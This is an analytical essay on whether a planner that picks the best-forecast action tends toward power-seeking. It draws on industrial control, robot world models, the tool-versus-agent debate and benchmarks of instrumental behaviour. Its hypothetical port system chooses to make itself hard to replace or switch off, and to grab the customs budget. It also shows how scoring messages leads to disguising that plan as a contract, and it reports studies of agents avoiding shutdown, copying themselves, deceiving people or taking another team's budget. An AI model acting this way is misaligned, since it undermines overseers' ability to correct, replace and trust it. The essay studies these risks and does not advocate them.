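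Vendors told Qin and Badgwell of more than 4,600 applications of model predictive control through 1999, over twice as many as in the pair's survey five years earlier. Of the applications that Qin and Badgwell could classify, 67 per cent were in refining. The total is rough, because each vendor decided what counted as one application, and it excludes controllers that companies developed in-house. The largest controller listed ran an olefins plant, regulating 603 outputs by adjusting 283 inputs.

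In a modern plant, the predictive controller is one of several control layers. A plant-wide optimizer calculates the most profitable settings every day, and a local optimizer refines the targets for each unit every hour. The predictive controller moves the unit toward those targets every minute, and simpler controllers make adjustments every second.

Google has used similar systems to cool its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes neural networks that forecast every five minutes how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system eliminates low-confidence actions, then picks those with the lowest forecast energy use that satisfy its safety constraints. A local control system checks the choice against its own limits, and operators can take back control at any time. Over nine months, the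 improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 per cent to around 30 per cent. An earlier version only made recommendations, but operators said carrying them out took too much effort.

Also in 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues described a controller for the fans and water valves on one of Google's server floors (*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*). It used a simple linear model, optimized about 1,200 variables at a time and replanned every 30 seconds. They estimated that it could save about 9 per cent of the floor's cooling costs.

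Their experiment also showed why the model needs to learn what actions cause. They trained one version on a week of records from the old controllers and another on three hours of deliberate random changes. With temperature and pressure near their targets, the average control cost was 117.9 for the first version and 110.2 for the second. The old controllers had always kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed amount warmer than the water entering it. A model trained on their records could learn that relationship instead of what the valves and fans did.

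Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used an algorithm similar to Gamble and Gao's in two commercial facilities. At each step, it usually chose

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a:\;\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\,\le\,c_{\max}} \left[\,\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\,\right]$$

In this formula, $\mu_E(a)$ is the forecast energy use, and $\mu_c(a)$ is the forecast of a reading, such as a temperature, that must stay below $c_{\max}$. Each $\sigma$ measures how much several neural networks disagree about the forecast, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily that disagreement counts against an action. The system compared up to 100,000 candidates at a time and occasionally tried a different action to improve its data. This procedure is almost exactly the port's argmax loop with a veto. The system used 9 and 13 per cent less energy than the existing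 controllers at the two sites.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two experiments as reinforcement learning, but does not count Google's data-centre cooling unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. The classification makes little difference here, because both systems forecast the results of candidate actions and pick the one with the best forecast.

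### Robots that plan with learned world models

A refinery's model covers one plant, but robotics researchers now train much broader models on video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) started with more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a model that predicts what a scene will look like after a given movement. To give the robot a task, a person shows it a photograph of the desired result. The system searches for movements that would bring the scene closest to the photograph, as measured in the model's compressed description of images. It carries out the first movement, observes the scene again and replans.

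The search samples random sequences of movements, keeps the best ones, samples more sequences like them and repeats. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the robot arms reached the desired position in every trial. They picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent, with ten trials for each object in each laboratory. For the cup and box tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages.

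In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) explain why such photographs help. To put a cup in a bowl, a robot arm first has to reach for the cup, which can make the scene look less like a photograph of the finished task. A planner that looks only a few movements ahead may therefore avoid reaching for it. On a real arm, planning directly toward the final photograph failed in all 80 trials. When a video model generated pictures of the intermediate stages, the success rate rose to 55.0 per cent. It reached 68.8 per cent when a policy trained on human demonstrations also suggested where to start the search. On its own, that policy succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time.

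Reaching for the cup is a small instrumental step with an immediate drawback and a later benefit, like a5 at the port. Liu and colleagues' planner did not find this step because its horizon was too short, and they solved the problem by using a different predictor to supply the intermediate goals.

Larger models may need less of this help. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and had them plan toward a single photograph of the final state. On a real robot arm, success at grasping, lifting and placing objects improved with model size. In simulation, only models trained with more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations could solve object-interaction tasks that required temporarily moving away from the goal.

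Other recent planners have reached high success rates on their own tests. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 86.1 per cent across four families of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent for an updated version of V-JEPA 2. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reports an average of 96.5 per cent across four tasks. The tests differ too much to rank these systems against those tested on real arms.

Forecast errors are still a problem. In *Grounded in Contact* (2026), a model that gave a single forecast for each action predicted success for 12 of the 15 picks it chose, but the real arm succeeded at only seven. The same bias made the port's best-looking plans disappointing when their forecasts contained random errors. The arm succeeded about twice as often with models that forecast a range of possible results.

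### LeCun's objective-driven design

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, has proposed building much more general AI in this way. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a world model predicts the results of imagined actions, a cost module scores them, and an actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost. Designers would fix part of the cost so that learning could not change it. A trainable critic would estimate costs beyond the end of the plan, much like the end-of-plan estimate in an industrial controller. LeCun later called this approach objective-driven AI and argued that designers could make it safe by building guardrails into the objectives.

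Like the port's loop, the design has the advantage that its basic goals are explicit. It also prevents training from gradually removing a guardrail. But a fixed guardrail protects only against what its designers described. When the port's managers added a fixed penalty for making the system harder to replace, the loop avoided a5 and took control of the customs budget instead.

Luo and colleagues' experience suggests that writing complete guardrails would be difficult. Their cooling system adjusted only 12 settings but was subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what happened afterwards. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but found it very hard to list every rule in advance. Some of the rules they listed conflicted, and at times the system had no permitted action.

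### Why these controllers have not sought power

Qin and Badgwell discuss many limitations of industrial controllers, including poor models, difficult tuning and instability. They do not describe any controller that tried to gain resources or resist being switched off. Google's operators could also take back control of its cooling system at any time. This long record is good evidence that searching over forecasts does not, by itself, produce power-seeking. How far the record applies to the port depends on why it contains no power-seeking.

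The controllers have many options. Google's system chose among billions of actions, and the olefins plant had 283 inputs. They also find indirect ways to reach their targets. Luo and colleagues' system sometimes used more power in the cooling towers to produce colder water, because this saved more power in the chillers. But every action available to that system was a setting for cooling equipment, which limited what any plan could do.

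A short horizon also explains some of the record. Luo and colleagues' model predicted 15 minutes ahead, which leaves little time for a gain in control to be useful. But Qin and Badgwell describe an older method, linear quadratic Gaussian control, that uses an infinite horizon, and they cite an estimate that it may have thousands of real-world applications. If a short horizon were the only safeguard, we would expect these controllers to cause trouble.

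The most important reason is probably what the models leave out. Lazic and colleagues' model included air temperatures, air pressures, fan speeds, valve positions, water temperature and server power. It had no variables for operators, budgets or an off switch, so making the controller harder to turn off could not have improved a plan's forecast, even with a one-year horizon. In Carlsmith's terms, these controllers plan without strategic awareness.

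Leaving operators out of the list of variables might not be enough if the model learns directly from long-term results. Suppose a cooling system can use an unusual setting that saves 14 per cent of energy or a familiar one that saves 13 per cent. The unusual setting worries the operators, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they will switch back to the old controller after an hour and keep it on for the rest of the week. Ignoring that first hour, the expected saving over the week is

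$$0.9 \times 14 + 0.1 \times 0 = 12.6 \text{ per cent}$$

The system would choose the unusual setting if it had an accurate 15-minute forecast, but the familiar one if it had an accurate one-week forecast, because the familiar setting keeps the system running. A neural network trained on a week of energy use after each setting could learn this without any variable for operators. The result would be harmless, and the operators might prefer it, but the calculation is the same as the one that favours a5.

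Many industrial targets also give little reason to seek more control. Once a room is at 20 degrees, more resources can't bring it any closer to the target. A target such as containers per year has no such limit.

### What changes with a general predictor and text actions

| | Industrial controller | Robot with a learned world model | General predictor choosing among text plans |
|---|---|---|---|
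| What an action can do | Adjust valves, fans and pumps | Move an arm and gripper a short distance | Anything that people or software will do in response |
| Horizon | Often minutes or hours | Usually a few movements | Any date the user enters |
| Operators, budgets and off switches | Usually absent from the model | Mostly absent from the training data for actions | Included wherever they affect the forecast |

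The limit on actions almost disappears when a controller can choose text. Adjusting a valve only changes a flow, but a written plan can include requests for somebody to sign a contract, move money or run a program.

The port also loses the protection of a narrow model. Google's operators could switch off AI control, and the controller did not model that possibility, whereas the port's forecasts for the year include it.

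Today's robot planners lie somewhere in between. V-JEPA 2 trained on internet videos that contain plenty of people, but it learned the effects of actions from clips of a robot arm, each about four seconds long. A planner with that training might recognize a person near the table but be unable to predict whether the person will switch it off.

The port's managers can still keep the horizon short by setting a one-day target, just as an engineer can plan 15 minutes ahead. But the robot experiments show how much a short horizon can hurt performance, so developers have a strong reason to extend it. They can also train a model on human demonstrations to supply intermediate goals, as Liu and colleagues did with their video model. These goals will tend to resemble what people would do, but this approach also limits the planner to tasks that people can demonstrate.

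Engineers could keep the system closer to ordinary model predictive control by keeping the model narrow. If the port's berth service modelled only ships, cranes and berths, the shipping company director's vote on whether to keep the system would not lead it to favour that company, even with a one-year target. The forecasts would be less accurate because they would ignore the effects of people's decisions. The port would also have to train the model on how ships and cranes move, because a model trained directly on yearly container counts could learn the director's influence from the records.

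## Recommending the best action versus carrying it out

The port's managers could have the loop print its choice as a recommendation instead of carrying it out, as an early version of Google's cooling system did. The loop would still return a5, the action that makes the scheduling system hard to replace or switch off, but nothing would happen unless the managers agreed.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

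In the 2012 essay excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well.

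Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because neither scoring routes nor displaying the best one includes an instruction to get the driver to take it. He considered it a category error to say that the program "wants" something, and for the same reason he distinguished a tool from an AI that has its own goals and is trapped in a box.

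Karnofsky thought that having a very capable AI recommend actions instead of carrying them out would make it far safer without making it much less useful. He thought people could look into its reasoning without fearing deliberate deception, and could test a scoring rule before giving it to an agent. If the AI needed more data, it could explain what it would collect and let people decide whether to collect it.

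Karnofsky gave a more concrete version, using AIXI, in the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it by a fixed method and answer questions about the policy's effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would examine the policy and adjust the scoring until the result looked safe, and would automate more only after the program had reliably produced good policies. He preferred this kind of experiment to working out a complete theory of safe AI in advance.

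All of this requires that planning can be separated from acting. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion, one participant suggests that replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" turns any tool into an agent, and someone replies that planning and acting are not completely separate. Long projects support the objection. A one-year plan for the port would need revising after every storm, so the managers would have to either approve each revision or approve in advance a rule for making them, which is close to letting the system act.

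### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that writing a program to do it would involve most of the same difficulties as writing an agent. Real route planners can't loop over every possible action, as Karnofsky's sketch does. They use methods such as A*, which explores the most promising routes first, based on an estimate of the distance left. Faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best.

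Harder problems lack a good estimate to guide the search. Anyone can check what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about 30 years to write a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A general planner would therefore return whichever good plan its search happened to find easily, and someone who knew only the scoring rule could not predict which one.

Yudkowsky's four unexplained components were understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for a plan and explaining the plan. In the port example, only the last is still a problem, because the managers wrote the scoring rule, the forecasts are accurate and the list has only five actions.

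Some plans are too complicated for people to check. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that produces a cancer-curing protein, people can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold. But a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found, and Bostrom made a similar point about problems whose solutions are easy to test. No such test exists for a plan to run a port for a year.

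An explanation also has to leave things out. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If a program has no record that she values the music, it might describe the plans as equivalent, but it would never finish if it listed every consequence. Karnofsky replied that developers regularly solve such problems. He gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't work the way a driver thinks but has a display that helps drivers understand the route. Yudkowsky countered that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of doing so. Neither offered evidence.

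### Scoring the action or scoring the message

Developers might try to solve the explanation problem by adding it to the score. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

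The program chose its answer for the effect it would have on the patient. A tool in Karnofsky's sense solves a different problem:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(Y_T) \mid do(a)\,\right] \qquad m^* = \arg\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(Y_T) \mid do(\text{show } m)\,\right]$$

The first formula picks the best action, and a fixed routine then prints it. The second picks the message $m$ that leads to the best outcome once somebody has read it. With invented figures, and assuming that the port keeps its usual schedule (3.65 million containers) if the managers reject the advice, the two can differ a great deal:

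| Message | Chance that the managers follow it | Containers if they do (thousands) | Average for showing the message (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a3, described plainly | 0.90 | 3,900 | 3,875 |
| a4, described plainly | 0.20 | 4,300 | 3,780 |
| a5, described plainly | 0.05 | 4,450 | 3,690 |
| a5, described as a ten-year scheduling contract | 0.80 | 4,450 | 4,290 |

A loop that scores actions prints a5 in plain words, which the managers will almost certainly refuse, whereas a loop that scores messages describes a5 as a contract, which they will probably sign. If the message-scoring loop could choose only among the three plain descriptions, it would recommend the longer night shift (a3), because its forecasts would include the managers' likely refusals. Forecasting people's reactions can therefore make the recommendations more acceptable if the loop can't also choose the wording.

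### Armstrong on summaries

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, argues that choosing how to summarize plans is nearly the whole problem. He imagines asking a tool to prevent human suffering. One might hope for a list with two entries, killing everyone and curing all diseases, from which people would pick the second. But the list would more likely contain endless variations on killing and lobotomizing people, and the good plans might not appear at all. (It would still be useful, as Armstrong says, because it would show the developers that their scoring was wrong.)

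The entries wouldn't be so explicit, either. An efficient plan would consist of steps such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, so readers would depend on the summary to learn what the steps would lead to. If the developers defined a good summary as one that people in the future would agree was good, the top plan might be one that rewires people's minds so that they agree. A more objective definition might omit something important, such as human autonomy, and the search would sacrifice it. People couldn't choose a definition by comparing summaries of important plans, because they wouldn't know what the plans really were. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong considers these weak protection.

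One commenter objects that a tool only reports which plans score highest and isn't trying to produce the output with the best effect. This is true of a tool that scores actions and prints them by a fixed routine. But developers now often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters easily accept text that is fluent but wrong. A model trained this way to explain plans may learn to write explanations that please people, even if nobody wrote a rule for scoring messages.

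An honest predictor partly solves this problem, because the managers can question it about the plan directly if they think of the right questions. If they ask how likely they are to be able to replace the scheduling system a year after signing the contract, the answer has not been selected for its effect on them.

Armstrong also explains how the ranking of plans changes when people carry them out themselves. An agent could execute a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People following the same instructions would stop after a victim or two, so the plan would rank low under an accurate forecast. The high-ranking plans are those nobody will want to stop until it is too late. They will also tend to bring people back to the AI for more advice, since that makes almost any plan work better. Armstrong concludes that the plans will have preferences even if the AI has none.

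In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argues that the best plan for many goals may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, because the AI is one of its user's most powerful resources. A commenter replies that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would have no need to become an agent. Armstrong answers that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, carrying out the plan can still turn it into an agent. The port's a6 is a plan of this kind, since it hands full control to a planning program.

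### Plans that the search itself carries out

Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that software might do harm before it recommends anything. In passages quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he describes a search powerful enough to plan its own work, including what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. The best plan it finds might start with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the search. If the software can act on that plan, the catastrophe would happen before the user sees a result.

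The port's loop can't do this, because its code fixes every step of the search. The risk applies to software that manages its own computing resources or writes programs while it looks for an answer. Karnofsky specified fixed data and a fixed list of actions to exclude such behaviour, but these restrictions would probably make a planner less capable.

Even a search that only prints its results can find dangerous plans. A speaker quoted in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* says that the difficulty lies in the search for powerful plans, and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that decides and acts. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems was less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output brings about outcomes in the world. That matters more for a planner, which ranks its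 recommendations by their consequences, than for a pocket calculator.

### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Even a safe tool might later be turned into an agent. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools, partly because tools have to wait for people. Suppose the port's loop takes one second to order the berths and a manager takes ten minutes to approve the order. Making the loop instant would save only one of the 601 seconds, while removing the manager would cut each decision to one second.

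People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games from about 2007, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

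Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose what to learn from. Suppose the port needs to find the highest safe wind speed for a crane among 1,000 possible settings. A system that chooses its own tests can halve the remaining range each time and find it in ten tests. A system that receives the results of random tests would typically need hundreds. AlphaGo is a larger example of this benefit. It first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

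This second argument proves less than the first about the port. Many of Gwern's examples concern choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely. A predictor can make those choices to improve its accuracy without gaining any preference about containers. When it needs an experiment, it can recommend one, as Karnofsky suggested, although that takes longer.

Gwern also shows how a system that only recommends can come to select for consequences. YouTube once chose videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes later effects into account. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Gwern suspects something similar of Google Maps, because drivers act on its routes and Google presumably tests which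 versions people use most. If so, Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool, is what Gwern calls a "secret agent". The route calculation would have no goal, but Google would be selecting versions of it for their effects on drivers.

### How the predictions look in late 2026

Karnofsky thought in 2012 that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because nearly all software worked that way. Yudkowsky disputed this, pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust the fuel mix without a person's approval, and that trading programs place orders within microseconds.

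Events have supported Yudkowsky and Gwern on this question. Companies now sell language models as agents that write and run code, operate websites and work for long periods without approval for each step. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security. But much of the demand for agents came from people with ordinary reasons, like the operators who were tired of copying settings into Google's cooling system.

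The record on the claim about intelligence is more mixed. In 2021 Ngo cited the language model GPT-3 as evidence that a system could reason without being very agentic, while Yudkowsky suspected that enlarging such models would not be enough for general intelligence. Training models to predict text gave them very broad knowledge, which is more than Gwern's argument would lead one to expect. Developers then made the models better at long tasks through reinforcement learning, which trains them on actions.

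Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalled having thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why experts were unconcerned about AI risk. He changed his view of the experts as he got to know the field, but that change doesn't imply that tools would be unsafe.

### How carefully people check

Experiments with people who receive AI advice suggest that requiring human approval does not reliably stop bad recommendations. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. For 12 of the last 40 images, the researchers deliberately gave a wrong suggestion. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the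 figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People tended to improve the results where they were already better than the AI and worsen them where they were not, which fits Gwern's account of chess.

But average performance is the wrong measure for some purposes. Managers who rejected a5 in favour of a3 would lower the year's forecast, and their choice would count as a human error in an experiment that measured only containers.

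### What approval changes

Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he hadn't made much progress in saying precisely what we gain by requiring human approval. At the port, part of the gain is time, because a loop with direct access to the port's accounts and computers could carry out a5 in seconds during the night. If people have to sign the contracts and change the passwords, the process takes days, and any of them may notice what is happening.

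Approval also filters the recommendations, but only as well as the managers' attention allows. Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes and catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions, while a glance catches 10 per cent. In an eight-hour day, the managers can review 24 recommendations carefully. If the loop makes 240, they can review only a tenth of them, and the share of dangerous actions they catch falls to

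$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

The managers could recover much of the loss by using the predictor's harm forecasts to choose which 24 to review, much as an automated veto would use them.

Adding the managers' approval to the port's loop doesn't change how it ranks plans. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, treats goal-directedness and human oversight as separate dimensions, and adding approval changes only the oversight. If the managers reject a5, the loop offers a4, just as it would after a veto. Suppose a language model has added 300 dangerous plans that score higher than a3, and the managers mistakenly approve one dangerous plan in 100. If their mistakes are independent and they ask for the next plan after each rejection, the chance that they approve a dangerous plan before they reach a3 is about 95 per cent.

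Karnofsky's procedure for AIXI is better than this because people change the scoring when they see a bad policy. But they keep changing it until the policy looks safe, so they may also end up with a policy whose dangers they failed to notice.

### Showing every forecast or only the winner

The managers will find a5 easier to reject if they can see the alternatives. A screen that shows only "a5: 4.45 million containers" gives them one figure to accept or refuse. The full table shows that choosing a3 instead would mean 550,000 fewer containers but would reduce the probability of serious harm from 0.20 to 0.005. Many managers would accept that tradeoff if they saw it.

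A program that prints all five rows in a fixed order doesn't select an action. The managers can apply whatever values they have, including ones they couldn't have written into $U$, and they finally use the predictor's forecast of harm. Karnofsky's tool falls between the two displays because it recommends one action but also reports others that score well, just as the quiz-playing computer Watson could display its top candidate answers with their scores.

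A complete list is practical only when there are few options. The port has 244 million possible year-long sequences of monthly actions, too many for anyone to read. Any shorter list requires a selection, and selecting the 100 highest forecasts reintroduces the argmax. About 49 million of the sequences begin with a5, so all 100 might be variations on a5, much like Armstrong's long list of ways to kill everyone.

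The program could instead show the best plan for each possible first action, which reduces the list to five again. But the best plan that begins with a3 might well take a5 in the second month. The managers would see a familiar first step with an unusually high forecast, and they would need to read the other eleven steps to find out why.

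## What experiments and deployed systems show

The port's loop returns a5, the action that makes its scheduling system hard to replace or switch off, because the invented forecasts rank it first. To find out how often real loops make such choices, researchers would need a test with four features:

1. Developers trained the predictor only for accuracy, never on what its answers led to.
2. Ordinary code picks the action with the highest forecast.
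3. Researchers count how often the chosen action gains power that the task didn't require, and compare this with a random choice from the same candidates.
4. They vary the range of candidates and the date of the target separately.

In the port, the loop's choice depends on the last feature as follows:

| Candidate set | One-day target | One-year target |
|---|---|---|
| a1 to a3 | a3: extend the night shift | a3: extend the night shift |
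| a1 to a5 | a3: extend the night shift | a5: make the system hard to replace or switch off |

A researcher who started with the narrow set and the short target and changed only one of them would see no power-seeking, so the test has to cover all four combinations.

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study with all four features, though one may exist. For example, the MONA experiments varied the optimization horizon, but they measured reward hacking and used agents trained by reinforcement learning. Other studies have one or two of the features.

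### Language models that simulate web actions

WebDreamer comes closest on the first two features. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built it because many actions on websites, such as placing an order, can't be undone. At each step a language model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. A second model, the simulator, describes how the page would change after each remaining action. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scores each simulated result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system carries out

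$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} \; \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

where $o_t$ is the current page and $A_t$ is the candidate set. The scores are averages over several simulations.

Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulator and also trained a small one, Dreamer-7B. To produce its training data, software clicked and typed more or less at random on websites, and another model described what changed. Dreamer-7B learned to predict 3.1 million of these descriptions and received no reward for completing tasks. The table gives the percentage completed in three sets of web tasks.

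| Simulator | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent acts directly) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, the model Dreamer-7B started from | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |

Training the simulator only to predict made the combined system 4 to 5 percentage points better at its tasks, with no change to the loop. The simulated consequences mattered too. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulator and had the scoring model rate the actions directly, the system did only slightly better than an agent with no planning.

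This supports the claim that an accurate predictor and an argmax make a more effective agent. It gives almost no evidence about power, which the experiment didn't measure. The VisualWebArena tasks took only four or five steps on average, and an agent searching an online shop for a disk would gain little from more control. GPT-4o also supplied the scores, so only the simulator came from training on prediction alone.

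Gu and colleagues varied how many steps the system simulated. One step worked best, and two or three worked less well, mainly because the simulations began to include actions that weren't available on the predicted page. This variation changed the search depth but not how far away the target was, because the score reflected progress toward the finished task even with one simulated step.

Later systems also propose, simulate and score actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes SimuRA, which summarizes web pages in words and scores high-level actions before executing any of them. *R-WoM* (2025) simulates several steps ahead for agents that operate computers. When all the current candidates score badly, the system in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) generates new ones using an explanation of what was wrong. *Seer* (2026) adds simulation and a reusable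 evaluator to research agents without retraining them.

When a system plans with a learned model, forecast errors make it hard to isolate the effect of its planning horizon. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) removes those errors in robot planning by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. Planning still failed when the target lay beyond the steps the planner simulated. A test of whether longer horizons lead to more power-seeking could make the same substitution, but it would have to count power-gaining choices as well as successes.

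### MACHIAVELLI and power in text games

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games with labels for the power, harm and ethical violations in each scene. The power labels cover physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games. One player was trained with reinforcement learning to maximize game points. A second was trained the same way, but with a penalty for actions that a separate model classified as harmful or power-seeking. The third was LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model that chose actions without training on the games. Points are shown as a percentage of those available, and the other columns are scaled so that a random player scores 100.

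| Player | Points | Power | Harm to others' well-being | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-maximizing | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Reward-maximizing with penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 |

The reward-maximizing player gained far more power than the others, as expected from the general argument. The penalty removed most of the extra power with a loss of only two points. It worked better than the port managers' penalty, which applied only to a5, perhaps because it covered many kinds of power.

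The comparison with the language model is less informative. LLaMA 2 7B scored barely more points than the random player, so its low power may only reflect bad play. The totals also add up over a whole playthrough, so a player that survived longer would tend to have higher totals for everything. This could explain part of the difference, since the reward-maximizing player's totals were higher for every type of power and violation that Mujtaba and colleagues reported.

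That player resembles an argmax loop because it estimates the total future score for each action and favours high estimates. But it learned those estimates from 50,000 steps of its own play in each game, so its forecasts and its choices developed together. For a cleaner test, researchers could train a predictor on random playthroughs and have a separate loop choose the action with the highest forecast. They could then vary the available actions and the number of later scenes whose points count.

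### Tests of instrumental behaviour

Yufei He and colleagues introduced the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including a model avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

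Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran these tasks on 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think:

| Stage of training | Share of answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

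The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that software could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. A larger version of the model also gave instrumental answers less often at the end of training (22.4 per cent) than after imitation (35.5 per cent). So training on outcomes doesn't always make such answers more common. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that these narrow rewards create little incentive for a model to acquire resources or preserve itself. That fits the port example, where a5 had no advantage under the one-day target.

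The exact percentages are uncertain because two judging models agreed on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. Some tasks also encourage the behaviour. In one, an AI is organizing a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and it is told to include steps that people might not notice. The test measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do.

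In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the actions of ten models working as agents on seven office-style computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

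The eight versions of each task help show why. When the official procedure couldn't succeed, shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it helped with the task and about 0.5 per cent if it didn't.

Permission stayed the same in that last comparison, so it is the best evidence here that usefulness affects these choices. The result resembles the port's loop switching to another action when a crane breaks down. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users, and had no separate predictor or argmax whose contribution they could measure.

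### More selection from the same model

Researchers can isolate the effect of the loop by keeping the model that proposes actions fixed and changing only how they select from its proposals. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents working in a computer terminal. In the baseline, the agent carried out the first action it generated. In the other conditions, it generated four or eight actions at every turn, and a second language model picked the one most likely to make genuine progress.

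Selection raised accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent. Their mathematical explanation uses the advantage of an action,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

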